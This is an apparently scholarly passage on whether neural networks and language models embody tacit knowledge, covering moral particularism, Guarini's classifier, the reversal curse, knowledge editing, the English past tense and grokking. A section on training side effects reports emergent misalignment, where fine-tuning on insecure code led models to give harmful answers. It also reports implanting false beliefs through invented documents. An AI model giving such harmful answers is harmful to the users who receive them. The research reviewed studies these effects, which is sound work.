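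The brothers reported a test with the chess master Julio Kaplan. He had to add up numbers that he heard at a rate of about one a second while he played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move, and he still more than held his own. This is good evidence that Kaplan was not consciously working through rules. It is not evidence that his brain contained none, because defenders of stored rules expect those rules to operate without attention. (The psychologist Jonathan Haidt similarly holds that people usually make moral judgments by quick intuition and find reasons afterwards.)

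A principle might also describe an expert's decisions accurately even if she never applies it. Dreyfus thought that a program built from an expert's stated rules would never be as good as the expert. If he was right, the reason may be that the rules she states are poor, and better ones might exist.

### Moral particularism

Dancy's view, called moral particularism, is more radical. He thinks that moral questions have right answers, but that there are no moral principles from which the answers follow. Suppose you have borrowed a book from a friend. Normally, that is a reason to return it. If you then find out that he stole it from a library, Dancy thinks you have no reason at all to return it to him. The same feature can count for an act in one case, be irrelevant in a second and count against the act in a third. Dancy calls this holism about reasons.

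The example of the borrowed book does not refute principles by itself, since we could adopt the principle that people should return what they borrow unless the lender stole it. Dancy has to claim that such exceptions never end. His claim resembles Horgan and Tienson's about soft laws, but they still accept principles that hold other things being equal.

The philosopher Marcello Guarini distinguishes two kinds of principle that a particularist might reject. If "Killing is wrong" is a total standard and Jack killed Jill, then Jack did something wrong, and no further information can change this. If it is a contributory standard, killing always counts against an act, but something else, such as self-defence, can outweigh it. Many people reject total standards and accept contributory ones, but Dancy rejects both.

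### The pattern argument

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith object that particularism makes it impossible to learn moral words:

1. People learn to use "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples.
2. They can then apply these words correctly to cases that they have never met.
3. If the right acts in the examples had nothing in common beyond being called right, the examples would give a learner no guidance about new cases.
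4. Anyone who can apply the words to new cases must therefore be tracking a pattern that connects the features of acts with their rightness.

Dancy suggested in reply that neural networks might show how a person could learn the difference between right and wrong without moral principles. A network does follow rules, such as the one for correcting its weights, but these have no moral content.

This reply shows at most that a learner need not represent a moral principle. There could still be a pattern. A trained network always gives the same verdict for the same input, and if it judges new cases correctly, its weights specify a pattern that those cases fit. But Jackson, Pettit and Smith need this pattern to count as a principle, and their argument doesn't show that it is simple enough for anyone to use or understand. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models generalise by analogy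 with particular examples or by something closer to a rule.

### A network trained on killing and letting die

Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion by training neural networks to classify moral cases. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), he doubted that such networks support particularism, and he went on to examine the inside of one in detail.

Guarini's Moral Case Classifier has eight input units, 24 hidden units and one output unit. It receives a case one phrase at a time, such as "Jill", then "kills", then "Jack", then a motive or a consequence. After each phrase, 24 context units copy the hidden activations and feed them back at the next step, which gives the network a short-term memory. Each case involves Jack and Jill, one of two actions (killing or allowing to die), motives from a list of six and consequences from a list of eight. The output should be 1 for a permissible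 act and −1 for an impermissible one. Guarini trained the network to output a verdict on each part of a case as it came in, because training it only on complete cases was slower and sometimes failed.

He used 59 cases for training and 267 new ones for testing. They included violinist cases, which he based on a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson. In her example, you wake up connected to a famous violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. The network was to treat letting someone die to escape such an imposed burden as permissible, and killing someone to escape it as impermissible. Its verdicts on these cases, and on two simpler inputs, were as follows:

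| Input | Training cases | New cases | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing a death to escape an imposed burden | 4 | 33 | All permissible |
| Killing to escape an imposed burden | 4 | 33 | All impermissible |
| One person kills the other, with nothing added | 0 | Simple probe | Impermissible |
| An unfamiliar input in place of the action, and escape from a burden | 0 | Simple probe | Permissible |

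The last two rows suggest that killing counts against an act and that escaping a burden counts in its favour. When an act involves both, the killing outweighs the escape. A holist could answer that killing to escape a burden affects the verdict as a single unit, however its parts affect the verdict separately.

To rule this out, Guarini looked at the 24 hidden activations that each case produced. He used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The permissible and impermissible cases separated neatly along the main direction. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocent people generally moved a case towards the impermissible side, while self-defence and the relief of extreme suffering moved it towards the permissible side.

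He also used the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely a group is spread, to measure how far a case of killing to escape a burden was from each group. If one group centres on 0 with a standard deviation of 4, and another centres on 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the point 6 is nearer to the second centre. But it is 1.5 standard deviations from the first centre and 4 from the second, so by this measure it is closer to the first group. By the same measure, the killing case was closer to the permissible cases, even though the network's output classified it as impermissible.

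Guarini argues that escaping the burden outweighs killing in the hidden layer, and that the weights leading to the output reverse the balance. Each contribution keeps its direction and changes only in strength. If the combination worked as an indivisible whole, its resemblance to permissible cases would be hard to explain. He concludes that contributory standards whose strength can vary describe the network better than strong forms of holism do. He regards this analysis as preliminary and accepts that another measure of distance might give different results. The standards are only implicit in the network. Guarini (2013) notes in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* that the network cannot represent reasons explicitly or offer them to anyone.

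### What the classifier shows about particularism

Guarini's target here is stronger than Dancy's own view. Dancy allows features to have a default direction that the context can reverse. Guarini's argument against that version relies on intuitions about human cases. A large man is stuck in the only exit of a cave, and everyone inside will die unless he moves. The people inside might

- kill him;
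- wound him gravely;
- ask him to make an effort to get out.

Suppose that killing a man, wounding him, and asking him to move are each permissible when no milder act would save everyone. Killing him still seems much more like wounding him than like asking him to move. This is easy to explain if the objection to killing him still counts when saving everyone outweighs it, and hard to explain if saving everyone cancels that objection.

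The network itself is weaker evidence about ethics. Guarini chose the verdicts it learned, so it may have picked up contributory standards because his verdicts followed them. He also supplied the cases already divided into labelled features, so the network never had to work out which features of a messy situation matter. Much of the skill that interests Dreyfus and Dancy lies in noticing those features.

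A network can also learn a feature that has no fixed direction. Suppose an act is permissible if exactly one of two features is present. One hidden unit switches on if at least one feature is present, another switches on if both are, and the output unit subtracts the second activation from the first. Each feature then counts in favour of an act when the other is absent and against it when the other is present. Networks as such therefore support neither Guarini nor Dancy. But "exactly one of the two" is also a short, clear principle, so even if reasons change direction as Dancy says, there could still be principles.

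### Knowledge in the talk of experts

Collins approaches tacit knowledge through the sociology of science. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes how he sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor, which argued that the field's standard detectors could not work. One of the physicists called it professionally done, and they knew they might be ignoring an unknown Einstein, but they all decided not to follow it up. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the style seemed wrong to them, and they recognised a familiar kind of attack on relativity.

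Collins calls this collective tacit knowledge. Physicists acquire it during their training, mostly by talking to other physicists, and use it to judge what to take seriously. He distinguishes it from relational tacit knowledge, which people could state but have not yet stated. For example, some early builders of a type of gas laser put a heavy capacitor on the bench, where the circuit diagram seemed to allow it, and the laser did not work. Builders who had spent time with a successful group mounted the capacitor upside down just above the electrode, as that group did. This kept a wire short, which turned out to be essential, but the reason, inductance, became widely understood only later.

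Collins and Thorne argue that language models lack access to this kind of knowledge because they learn from writing and take no part in the conversations. When an idea is new, hardly anything has been written about it. As experts come to agree, they write more, and the models improve. On this view, the models seem to become more intelligent mainly because people have written down more of what they know. Collins and Thorne accept that better designs and training also help. But they think models may suddenly succeed on a particular kind of problem because solutions have spread in writing, because developers have adjusted the models after their main training, or both. They do not think such successes require a new general ability to reason.

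They did not give the physicists' paper to any models, but a related experiment comes closer to doing so. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) set up custom models to give priority to fringe papers on gravitational waves and on the fine-structure constant, and compared these models' answers with those of experts and standard models. They present the results as evidence of how easily fringe material can influence a model. But because they told the models to favour these papers, the experiment cannot show how well an ordinary model would recognise a fringe paper by itself.

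### The goat and the car

The main test that Collins and Thorne report uses the Monty Hall problem. A contestant chooses one of three doors, with a car behind one and goats behind the others. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch. Switching wins the car two times out of three. In 2023, Colin Fraser found that ChatGPT still recommended switching when he told it that the doors were glass and the contestant could see the car. Later versions got this right, perhaps because people had discussed the example online.

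In April 2025, Collins and Thorne tried a new version, in which the survivors of an apocalypse play the game. All twenty models in their panel advised switching to win the car. They also explained the original problem to fourteen people, asked them about the new version, and kept ten of the answers. All ten mentioned that a survivor might prefer a goat, in which case keeping the first box is better, since it contains a goat two times out of three.

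The difference is striking, but the comparison is not quite fair. Two of the four rejected answers were a bare "yes" and a bare "no", and the "yes" may have come from someone who missed the point just as the models did. Lack of access to expert conversation is also a doubtful explanation for the models' failure, since plenty of books mention that goats give milk and that cars need petrol. Collins and Thorne themselves suggest another description, "overshadowing", in which a familiar problem has such a dominant standard answer that a model ignores a change in the question. A model that makes this mistake has the relevant knowledge but fails to use it. In one case they cite, GPT-4o gave a cat a 50% chance of being alive after a day in Schrödinger's box, although in the question the cat was already dead when it went in.

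Collins and Thorne claim that models fail on any new kind of question, so success on a puzzle unlike anything in print would count against their view. Later success on the apocalypse version would not, because they predict that models will solve it once people have discussed it. They report a possible counterexample, in which Collins gave ChatGPT a version where the doors were opaque but the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, and it answered perfectly. Collins and Thorne call this result a puzzle. They could say that the discussion of glass doors had prepared the model, but then they would need to specify how different a problem must be to count as new. The panel's results are also for models from spring 2025, and a fair test of later models would need new problems.

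A more direct test of Collins's view would be to ask models and physicists which of a set of new papers are worth following up. If the models agreed with the physicists without having heard them talk, that would show that the relevant knowledge is available in writing. Collins and Thorne admit that models might "stumble on" similar criteria from written sources, but they think physicists would not trust a statistical substitute, partly because it would reject every radical idea. The test should therefore include some unusual papers that experts took seriously. Collins and Thorne also allow that a model could one day learn from speech if it had the structured training a physicist gets, not just a mass of recorded conversation.

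### Principles that nobody can state

Of these writers, only Dancy denies that the principles exist. Ramsey and colleagues deny that separate beliefs are at work if human memory resembles their networks, but a principle might still describe the judgments as a whole. Collins thinks that people can often state relational tacit knowledge later. He denies that a written account of collective tacit knowledge could replace membership of the group, but the members' decisions could still follow a pattern.

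Churchland and Dreyfus deny that anyone could state principles that match a skilled person's judgment. For Churchland, the obstacle is length. Guarini's classifier has 792 weights apart from any biases, so its entire pattern would fit on a few pages, but nobody could use it to make a decision. The pattern behind a person's moral judgments might be far longer. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* calls a principle "surveyable" if people can reason with it consciously, and estimates that a computer program of 200 million lines would fill about a thousand volumes. Nobody could reason with a principle that long, but it might still exist, and a brain might process it outside awareness. Dreyfus's experts would have the same experience of judging without rules whether or not their brains were processing such a principle.

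Dancy needs the stronger claim that no principle, however long, fits the cases. A network of limited size that judged new moral cases as well as a wise person would be evidence against him, even if nobody could explain in words how it did so.

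## Whether networks bring all relevant knowledge to bear

According to the argument from relevance, a network's standing structure lets background knowledge affect a judgment without a search. If so, changing one thing a network has learned should change every judgment that depends on it and no others. For example, when Dennett learns that the turkey is poisoned, he should put down the knife, keep the turkey away from the cat and ask who else has eaten some, but he should not start to doubt that there is beer in the fridge. A network can fail this test by changing too few judgments or by changing the wrong ones.

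### Information in the prompt and in the weights

A language model can receive a new fact through its prompt or through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of texts. When the fact is in the prompt, each word has its own activations, and the attention layers can compare the fact directly with the question. Fine-tuning instead changes the model's weights. The texts are no longer present when someone later asks a question, so the question has to evoke what the model learned from them.

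Horgan's argument concerns a network's weights, because morphological content lies in the network's standing structure. A fact in the prompt is more like a note that a person reads while she thinks. If a model draws the right conclusions from a prompt, its weights must hold some general knowledge of how to draw them, but the model may still be unable to draw the right conclusions from a fact stored in its weights.

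### Facts that work in one direction

Hardly any inference is simpler than the one from "A is B" to "B is A". Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about invented people, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. For some people the name always came first, and for others the description did. The largest model then answered new questions as follows:

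| Order in training | Correct in the same order | Correct in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

In twelve training runs across four sizes of GPT-3, models given a description assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. But when the prompt gave three solved examples followed by the statement, all four sizes reversed it at least 96% of the time.

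The rule for correcting errors may explain why. A small network might have one unit for each of two names and each of two descriptions, with separate weights for each direction. If names are always the inputs and descriptions the outputs, the weight from each name to its own description approaches 1, but training never corrects the weights from descriptions to names, which stay at 0. When given a description, the network then scores both names at 0. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a similar result, that the right answer gains no lead over any wrong one in a simplified model.

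Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named a parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training texts contained. People also find it harder to recall things backwards, and someone who knows the name of Tom Cruise's mother might not think of him on hearing it. But Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as a drop to zero.

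The failure depends partly on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, got about 80% right on a reversal task where Llama got none. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, reduced the problem by training a model on each text both forwards and backwards. But these remedies need not give the model a single, more flexible piece of knowledge. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) report internal measurements of models that had learned to reverse facts, which suggest that the models store the two directions as separate entries. If so, the two answers have no causal common factor, in Davies's terms.

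A model can use a fact somewhat better when the fact belongs to a larger body of knowledge. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) took facts about 110 kinds of animals and objects and replaced the words with nonsense, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on 2,200 short articles about this world. The model now did better than chance on reversals, but worse than when the articles were in its prompt. Lampinen and colleagues think other facts may have helped it. A model that has learned that birds include eagles may get from eagles to birds through the separate fact that eagles have wings. Holism describes this kind of indirect support, but they point out that the route may be associative rather than logical.

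When the articles said only which larger category a category belonged to, the model struggled to infer other facts about it, and having the articles in the prompt barely helped.

### Edits that do not spread

Meng and colleagues' rank-one edits changed a model's answer to one question and its paraphrases. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, asked what happens to the facts around it. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Their tests then include questions like these:

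| Question after the edit | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince becomes an answer |
| What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Carminowe's profession becomes an answer |
| Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe becomes an answer, since Prince founded it |
| Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe becomes an answer, since this is Prince's full name |
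| Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | The answer remains Tyka Nelson |
| Who is Prince's mother? | The answer remains the same |

They applied three editing methods to models with up to 20 billion weights. To make the test fair, they counted only edits that had worked and only questions about whose underlying facts the model had answered correctly beforehand. The edits almost always carried over to other names for the same person, but the methods did badly on the other kinds of question. With rank-one editing, GPT-2 correctly answered 27% of the questions that depend on a logical rule, such as the first in the table, and about 38% of those that combine the edit with another fact. It also answered only 38% of the questions about facts that should have stayed the same, such as the last in the table.

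So the edits spread both too little and too much. When Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of GPT-2's failures after rank-one edits, the model had kept its old answer in only 27% of them. In the rest, it declined to answer or gave a wrong or irrelevant answer. This fits the small network that stored P and Q, where an edit affected other inputs according to how much they overlapped with P, whether or not they were related to it. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) likewise traces these side effects to correlations between the model's internal representations.

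Cohen and colleagues also left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On randomly chosen facts, this raised the average score of a Llama model with 7 billion weights from 49% to 83%. The model could evidently work out many consequences from a fact in the prompt that it could not work out when the fact was edited into its weights.

However, editing is an artificial way to teach a model something, so its failures might reveal little about ordinary training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared a newer editing method with fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all treated a false claim as true. One claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then gave Llama 3.3 70B tasks where the claim was relevant but not mentioned, such as writing code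 for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Claims taught by editing did not carry over to such tasks, but claims taught through the documents usually did. A model that had learned a false law of gravity even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

This is much better evidence for holism, but fine-tuning may have stored conclusions that another model had already drawn from a prompt. That model wrote the documents from a detailed description of a world in which the claim was true, including some of its implications. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents worked better than paraphrases of the description, as one would expect if much of the spread came from the documents' content. They also had to mix in ordinary web pages and mark the invented documents with a tag, because otherwise the fine-tuned model tended to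 bring up the claim when answering unrelated questions.

Their results also bear on Fodor's "Quinean" feature, the fit between a belief and everything else a person believes. Claims that fitted the model's other knowledge were easy to implant and survived a debate with a second model, while claims that contradicted basic science were fragile. The model's other knowledge therefore affected what it accepted, but did not make everything it accepted consistent. The model with the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, yet called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

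Researchers are still working on how to spread single edits, judging by the title of *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026). The paper cites ChainEdit, a method that uses logical rules to help spread an edit. If such rules are needed, they do what Horgan and Tienson say the network's structure does.

### Inferring what no example states

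Fine-tuning can also have effects that go well beyond the training texts. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5 to predict distances between known cities and five places identified only by number. "City 50337", for example, was Paris. They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, and added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to memorised figures. Each place appeared in about 5,000 examples, none of which said what or where it was.

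The models nevertheless gave the right name for a numbered city 56% of the time. When asked to pick a common local food from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries, they gave the right one an average probability of 57%. They had no examples in the prompt and wrote out no reasoning.

In another task, models learned from the results of individual coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The researchers could identify which coin 22 out of 24 models had learned about by looking at the probabilities the models gave to the two options. No single flip contains this information, so training must have combined evidence from many flips.

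GPT-3.5 did better on all five of the study's tasks when it learned from training than when it was given up to 200 examples in the prompt and wrote out no reasoning. With only the prompt, it essentially failed the task about cities. Putting information in the prompt worked better in the earlier experiments, but that advantage is not general. It seems to hold when one or two statements settle the question and attention only has to find and combine them.

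Training linked City 50337 to French food but did not link "A Journey Through Time" to Daphne Barrington. A plausible explanation is that the easiest way to predict thousands of distances from City 50337 is to process its name much as the model already processes "Paris", so the name gains everything the model associates with Paris. Daphne Barrington is an invented person, so the model had no existing knowledge to connect her with. The same explanation covers an apparent exception to the reversal curse. Models trained only on a function's outputs for given inputs could also work out the input from the output. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models used existing knowledge of how to invert functions.

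The ability is unreliable. The models often failed on more complicated functions and did poorly when the examples came from a mixture of two functions with no names. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes a later test in which models learned facts about fictitious chatbots and then saw examples of a chatbot's answers. GPT-4o could infer which chatbot had produced some of the examples, but the smaller GPT-4o mini could not.

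### Training that changes unrelated answers

It makes sense to look for French food in Paris, but in other experiments the effects of training spread just as widely in ways that are much harder to justify. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

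Later studies found the same effect in many models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that even a single rank-one change to the weights can produce it. The edits that failed to spread from Prince to his siblings were also rank-one changes, so how far a change spreads does not depend only on its size. The paper also warns that measurements of the effect vary with who or what judges the answers and with the threshold used, and that the usual score does not separate harmful tendencies from a general loss of ability.

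When the training data presented the insecure code as educational, the harmful answers did not appear. This suggests that the models responded to what the examples were evidence of. Giving flawed code to an unsuspecting user might be a sign of malice, but writing it for a security lesson is little evidence of the author's character. If the models had only associated insecure code with harmful answers, the educational version should have produced some harmful answers too.

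Other results point to similarity. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the harm spreads unevenly, and that they could use a model's activations before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how it would do on a given question afterwards. The fine-tuning also tended to shift the activations for training and test questions in similar directions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reviews a related explanation based on "persona vectors". Researchers find such a vector by taking the difference between a model's activations after instructions to be evil and after instructions to be kind. Narrow fine-tuning moves the model along this direction, which can change its answers on every subject.

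These explanations do not exclude sensitivity to evidence. The model learned its similarities from a vast amount of human writing, and they may reflect real connections, such as one between sabotage and cruelty. We can only tell whether a model is following association or evidence in cases where the two diverge. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five models on such cases in *Generalization or Hallucination?* and found that the models draw conclusions from associated concepts in the same way whether or not one concept has any causal bearing on the other.

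Suppose the training texts describe several people who live in Lyon, speak French and are left-handed. If the model then learns that a new person lives in Lyon, it may conclude that she is left-handed just as readily as that she speaks French. A person would conclude only that she speaks French, knowing that moving to Lyon does not change which hand people write with. If networks brought everything relevant to bear on a judgment, such knowledge should make a difference, but in Huang and colleagues' experiments it seems not to have done so.

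The right change also depends on what a model is estimating. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that learned to give nineteenth-century names for birds and then acted in general as if it were living in the nineteenth century. This is a reasonable guess about what kind of text comes next, since texts with such names mostly date from that time, but an absurd belief about the present date. The insecure code may similarly be evidence about what sort of character is speaking. Horgan's argument is about beliefs that are sensitive to evidence about the world, and a language model's training rewards such beliefs only insofar as they help it predict text.

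Wide change alone is therefore poor evidence for holism. City 50337 is the best case, because the models reached a conclusion that the data supported and used it correctly on new subjects. But they may have done this by the same kind of association that fails in Huang and colleagues' experiments. A network can use a lot of knowledge without searching for it, and much of that knowledge will be relevant if earlier training linked things that really are connected. The network may still be unable to distinguish the links that matter to a particular question from those that don't.

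### Irrelevant details in the prompt

Dennett's third robot had to ignore what did not matter. A simple way to test this ability is to add an irrelevant detail to an arithmetic problem. If Anna picks 12 apples on Monday and 8 on Tuesday, and 5 of Tuesday's apples are small, she still has 20 apples. A model that subtracts the 5 has treated an irrelevant fact as relevant, even though the prompt contains all the information needed.

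Mirzadeh and colleagues added sentences of this kind to school maths problems. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) recounts that accuracy fell by up to 65%, and that they concluded the models match patterns instead of reasoning. The result does not fully support that conclusion, because school problems seldom contain unnecessary numbers, so a pupil might also assume that the 5 must be there for a purpose.

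*DAGGER* (2026) gives more recent scores, from maths problems in Bengali. Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model, fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems when they contained distracting details. The most harmful details were quantities that belonged to someone or something other than the subject of the question. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer did much better but still lost 14 to 20 percentage points. The best of them, Qwen 3-8B, got 71.4% right overall. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that irrelevant numbers also misled two larger models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. All these models came out in 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not show how easily such details mislead the strongest models of late 2026.

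The reasoning models in *DAGGER* used about five times as much text as the standard ones. A model can use that text to record which quantities belong to whom, then refer back to it later. If that is why the reasoning models do better, they handle relevance partly by making information explicit, which morphological content was supposed to make unnecessary.

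## Whether networks learn principles or many local regularities

A network that judges new cases correctly may have learned one principle that covers them all, or thousands of narrower regularities that each cover a few. You often can't tell which from its answers, because both give the same results on familiar kinds of cases. Researchers first argued about this in detail over the English past tense.

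### The English past tense

Most English verbs form the past tense by adding "-ed", but about 180 are irregular, such as "sing", which becomes "sang". Children learn the system in three overlapping stages. At first they use only a few common past tenses, most of them irregular, and get them right. Then they begin to add "-ed" to verbs they have never heard, so a child taught the invented verb "rick" may say "ricked". At this stage they also say "comed" or "camed", although they used to say "came". Finally, they return to the correct irregular forms and still add "-ed" to new verbs. Psychologists took the second stage as strong evidence that children acquire a rule, since they do not hear adults say "comed".

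*On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) describes a network that went through these stages without any statement of the rule. Rumelhart and McClelland compare such a system to a honeycomb, whose regular shape can be described by a rule but comes from the forces between balls of wax that do not contain that rule.

The network has 460 input units for the sounds of a verb's stem and 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense. Each unit stands for a sequence of three sound features, such as a vowel between two consonants that interrupt the breath (as in "came"). Every input unit connects directly to every output unit, which makes 211,600 weights. The weights all start at zero, and error correction adjusts them much as it did in the small network that stored P and Q.

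Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on the ten most common verbs, eight of them irregular, and went through the list ten times. They then added 410 verbs, of which 334 were regular, and went through all 420 verbs 190 times. The network did well on the first ten verbs until they added the others. For about the next twenty passes through the list, forms like "gived" were stronger than the correct forms of the common irregular verbs. By the end of training, the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

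A smaller network with eight input units and eight output units shows why this happens. Each input pattern switches on one unit from 1, 2 and 3, one from 4, 5 and 6, and one from 7 and 8. The regular output keeps the first two units and swaps 7 with 8, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. One of the 18 possible patterns, 1-4-7, is an exception whose output is the same as its input.

1. The network first learns the exception and one regular case, and treats them as two unrelated items.
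2. When training moves on to all 18 inputs, 17 cases in each round push the network towards swapping 7 and 8, and only one pushes it the other way. It begins to answer 1-4-8 for the exception.
3. As the regular cases come right, they cause fewer corrections. The exception still causes them, so it gradually builds up strong weights from units 1 and 4 to unit 7. After 500 rounds, the network nearly always gets all 18 right.

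Rumelhart and McClelland also tested the large network on 86 verbs that it had never met. For some of the 14 irregular ones it produced the right form beside a regularised one, such as "clung" beside "clinged". Among the 72 regular verbs,

- the correct form was the only strong response for 48;
- the correct form competed with another strong response for 12, as when "mail" gave both "mailed" and "membled";
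- only wrong forms were strong for 6, such as "slept" for "slip";
- no response was strong for 6, including "jump" and "soak".

They concluded that a child does not need to work out any rules, and that a past-tense rule may be only a description. But they did not think the network just stored a list of memorised pairs, because similar pairs share weights and reinforce each other.

### Pinker and Prince's criticisms

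The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince replied in 1988. Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism*, argue that the network is a poor model of what English speakers know:

- It receives only sounds, so it cannot give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses.
- Its code loses information. The Australian language Oykangand has the words *albal* ("straight") and *albalbal* ("ramrod straight"). They contain exactly the same three-sound sequences, so the network cannot distinguish them.
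- It could learn to reverse every word, turning "pit" into "tip", as easily as it could learn to leave words unchanged. No human language forms words by reversing them.
- The sound of "-ed" in "walked", "jogged" and "patted" depends on the sound before it, and the same pattern appears in adjectives such as "hooked", "long-nosed" and "one-handed". A separate network for each kind of word would have to learn the pattern afresh each time, and it would be a coincidence that they all learned the same one.

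Pinker and Prince also count 24 of the 72 new regular verbs as failures. This seems harsh, since the correct form was among the strong responses for 12 of the 24. Rumelhart and McClelland note that in one experiment young children gave the regular form of invented verbs only 51% of the time. Pinker and Prince reply that children improve as they grow up, and that no adult says "membled".

Their deepest objection is that nothing in the network represents verb stems in general. The regular rule adds an ending to any stem, whatever it sounds like, while the network has learned only responses to particular sounds. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2003) calls such a rule a relation between variables, such as "progressive = stem + ing". Verbs made from nouns provide some evidence that people have a rule of this kind. In the 1920s Americans began to use "joy-rided" as the past tense of a verb made from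 the noun "joy-ride", although the past tense of "ride" is "rode", so they were not simply going by the sound.

The three stages of learning are weaker evidence. Pinker and Prince sketch a learner that stores candidate rules, strengthens a rule whenever a verb fits it, and lets them compete. At first "spoke" might have a strength of 0.75 and "speaked" 0.4. After the learner sees more regular verbs, "speaked" might reach 0.8 and win. A system of explicit rules can therefore make the same mistakes as the network. The network's mistakes began just when its training changed from 20% regular verbs to 80%, and Rumelhart and McClelland admit that this schedule exaggerates the change a child would experience.

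Later networks fixed some of these faults. Some added hidden units, and one generalised to new verbs better than a symbolic learning program that had beaten earlier networks. A network that receives a word's meaning as well as its sound could also tell "ring" from "wring". But higher accuracy on new verbs does not show that a network has an operation that applies to any stem.

McClelland and Patterson compare the two views using other evidence. They argue that a symbolic rule should appear suddenly and apply regardless of a verb's sound or meaning, while a network should learn gradually and respond to both, as they say people do. But gradual learning doesn't settle the dispute, because the rules in Pinker and Prince's sketch also gain strength gradually. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had won, although the network's core ideas had spread widely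 in the study of language. Both sides could design a system that produced roughly the right verb forms, so settling the dispute required evidence about what was happening inside.

### Addition on a circle

The best evidence of this kind comes from a much simpler task, modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 in this way, so that 113 counts as 0. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

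The network soon got the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds. Let a and b be the numbers to add, p the number at which counting starts again, and k a whole number, which they call a frequency.

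1. The embedding layer turns a into cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), and does the same for b. This places each number on a circle, at an angle proportional to the number.
2. The attention layer and the multilayer perceptron combine the two angles into their sum, using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
3. For each possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). This is 1, the highest value a cosine can have, when a + b − c is a multiple of p, which makes c the correct answer.

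Suppose p is 7, k is 1, a is 3 and b is 5. The sum is 8, so the correct answer is 1.

- For 3, the cosine is −0.901 and the sine is 0.434.
- For 5, the cosine is −0.223 and the sine is −0.975.
- The cosine of the combined angle is (−0.901 × −0.223) − (0.434 × −0.975) = 0.62.
- Its sine is (0.434 × −0.223) + (−0.901 × −0.975) = 0.78.

These are also the cosine and sine for the number 1. The possible answers then score as follows:

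| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

With 113 numbers, one frequency does not separate the correct answer clearly from its neighbours. If k is 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the answers next to it score 0.998. The network therefore uses five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds their scores. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

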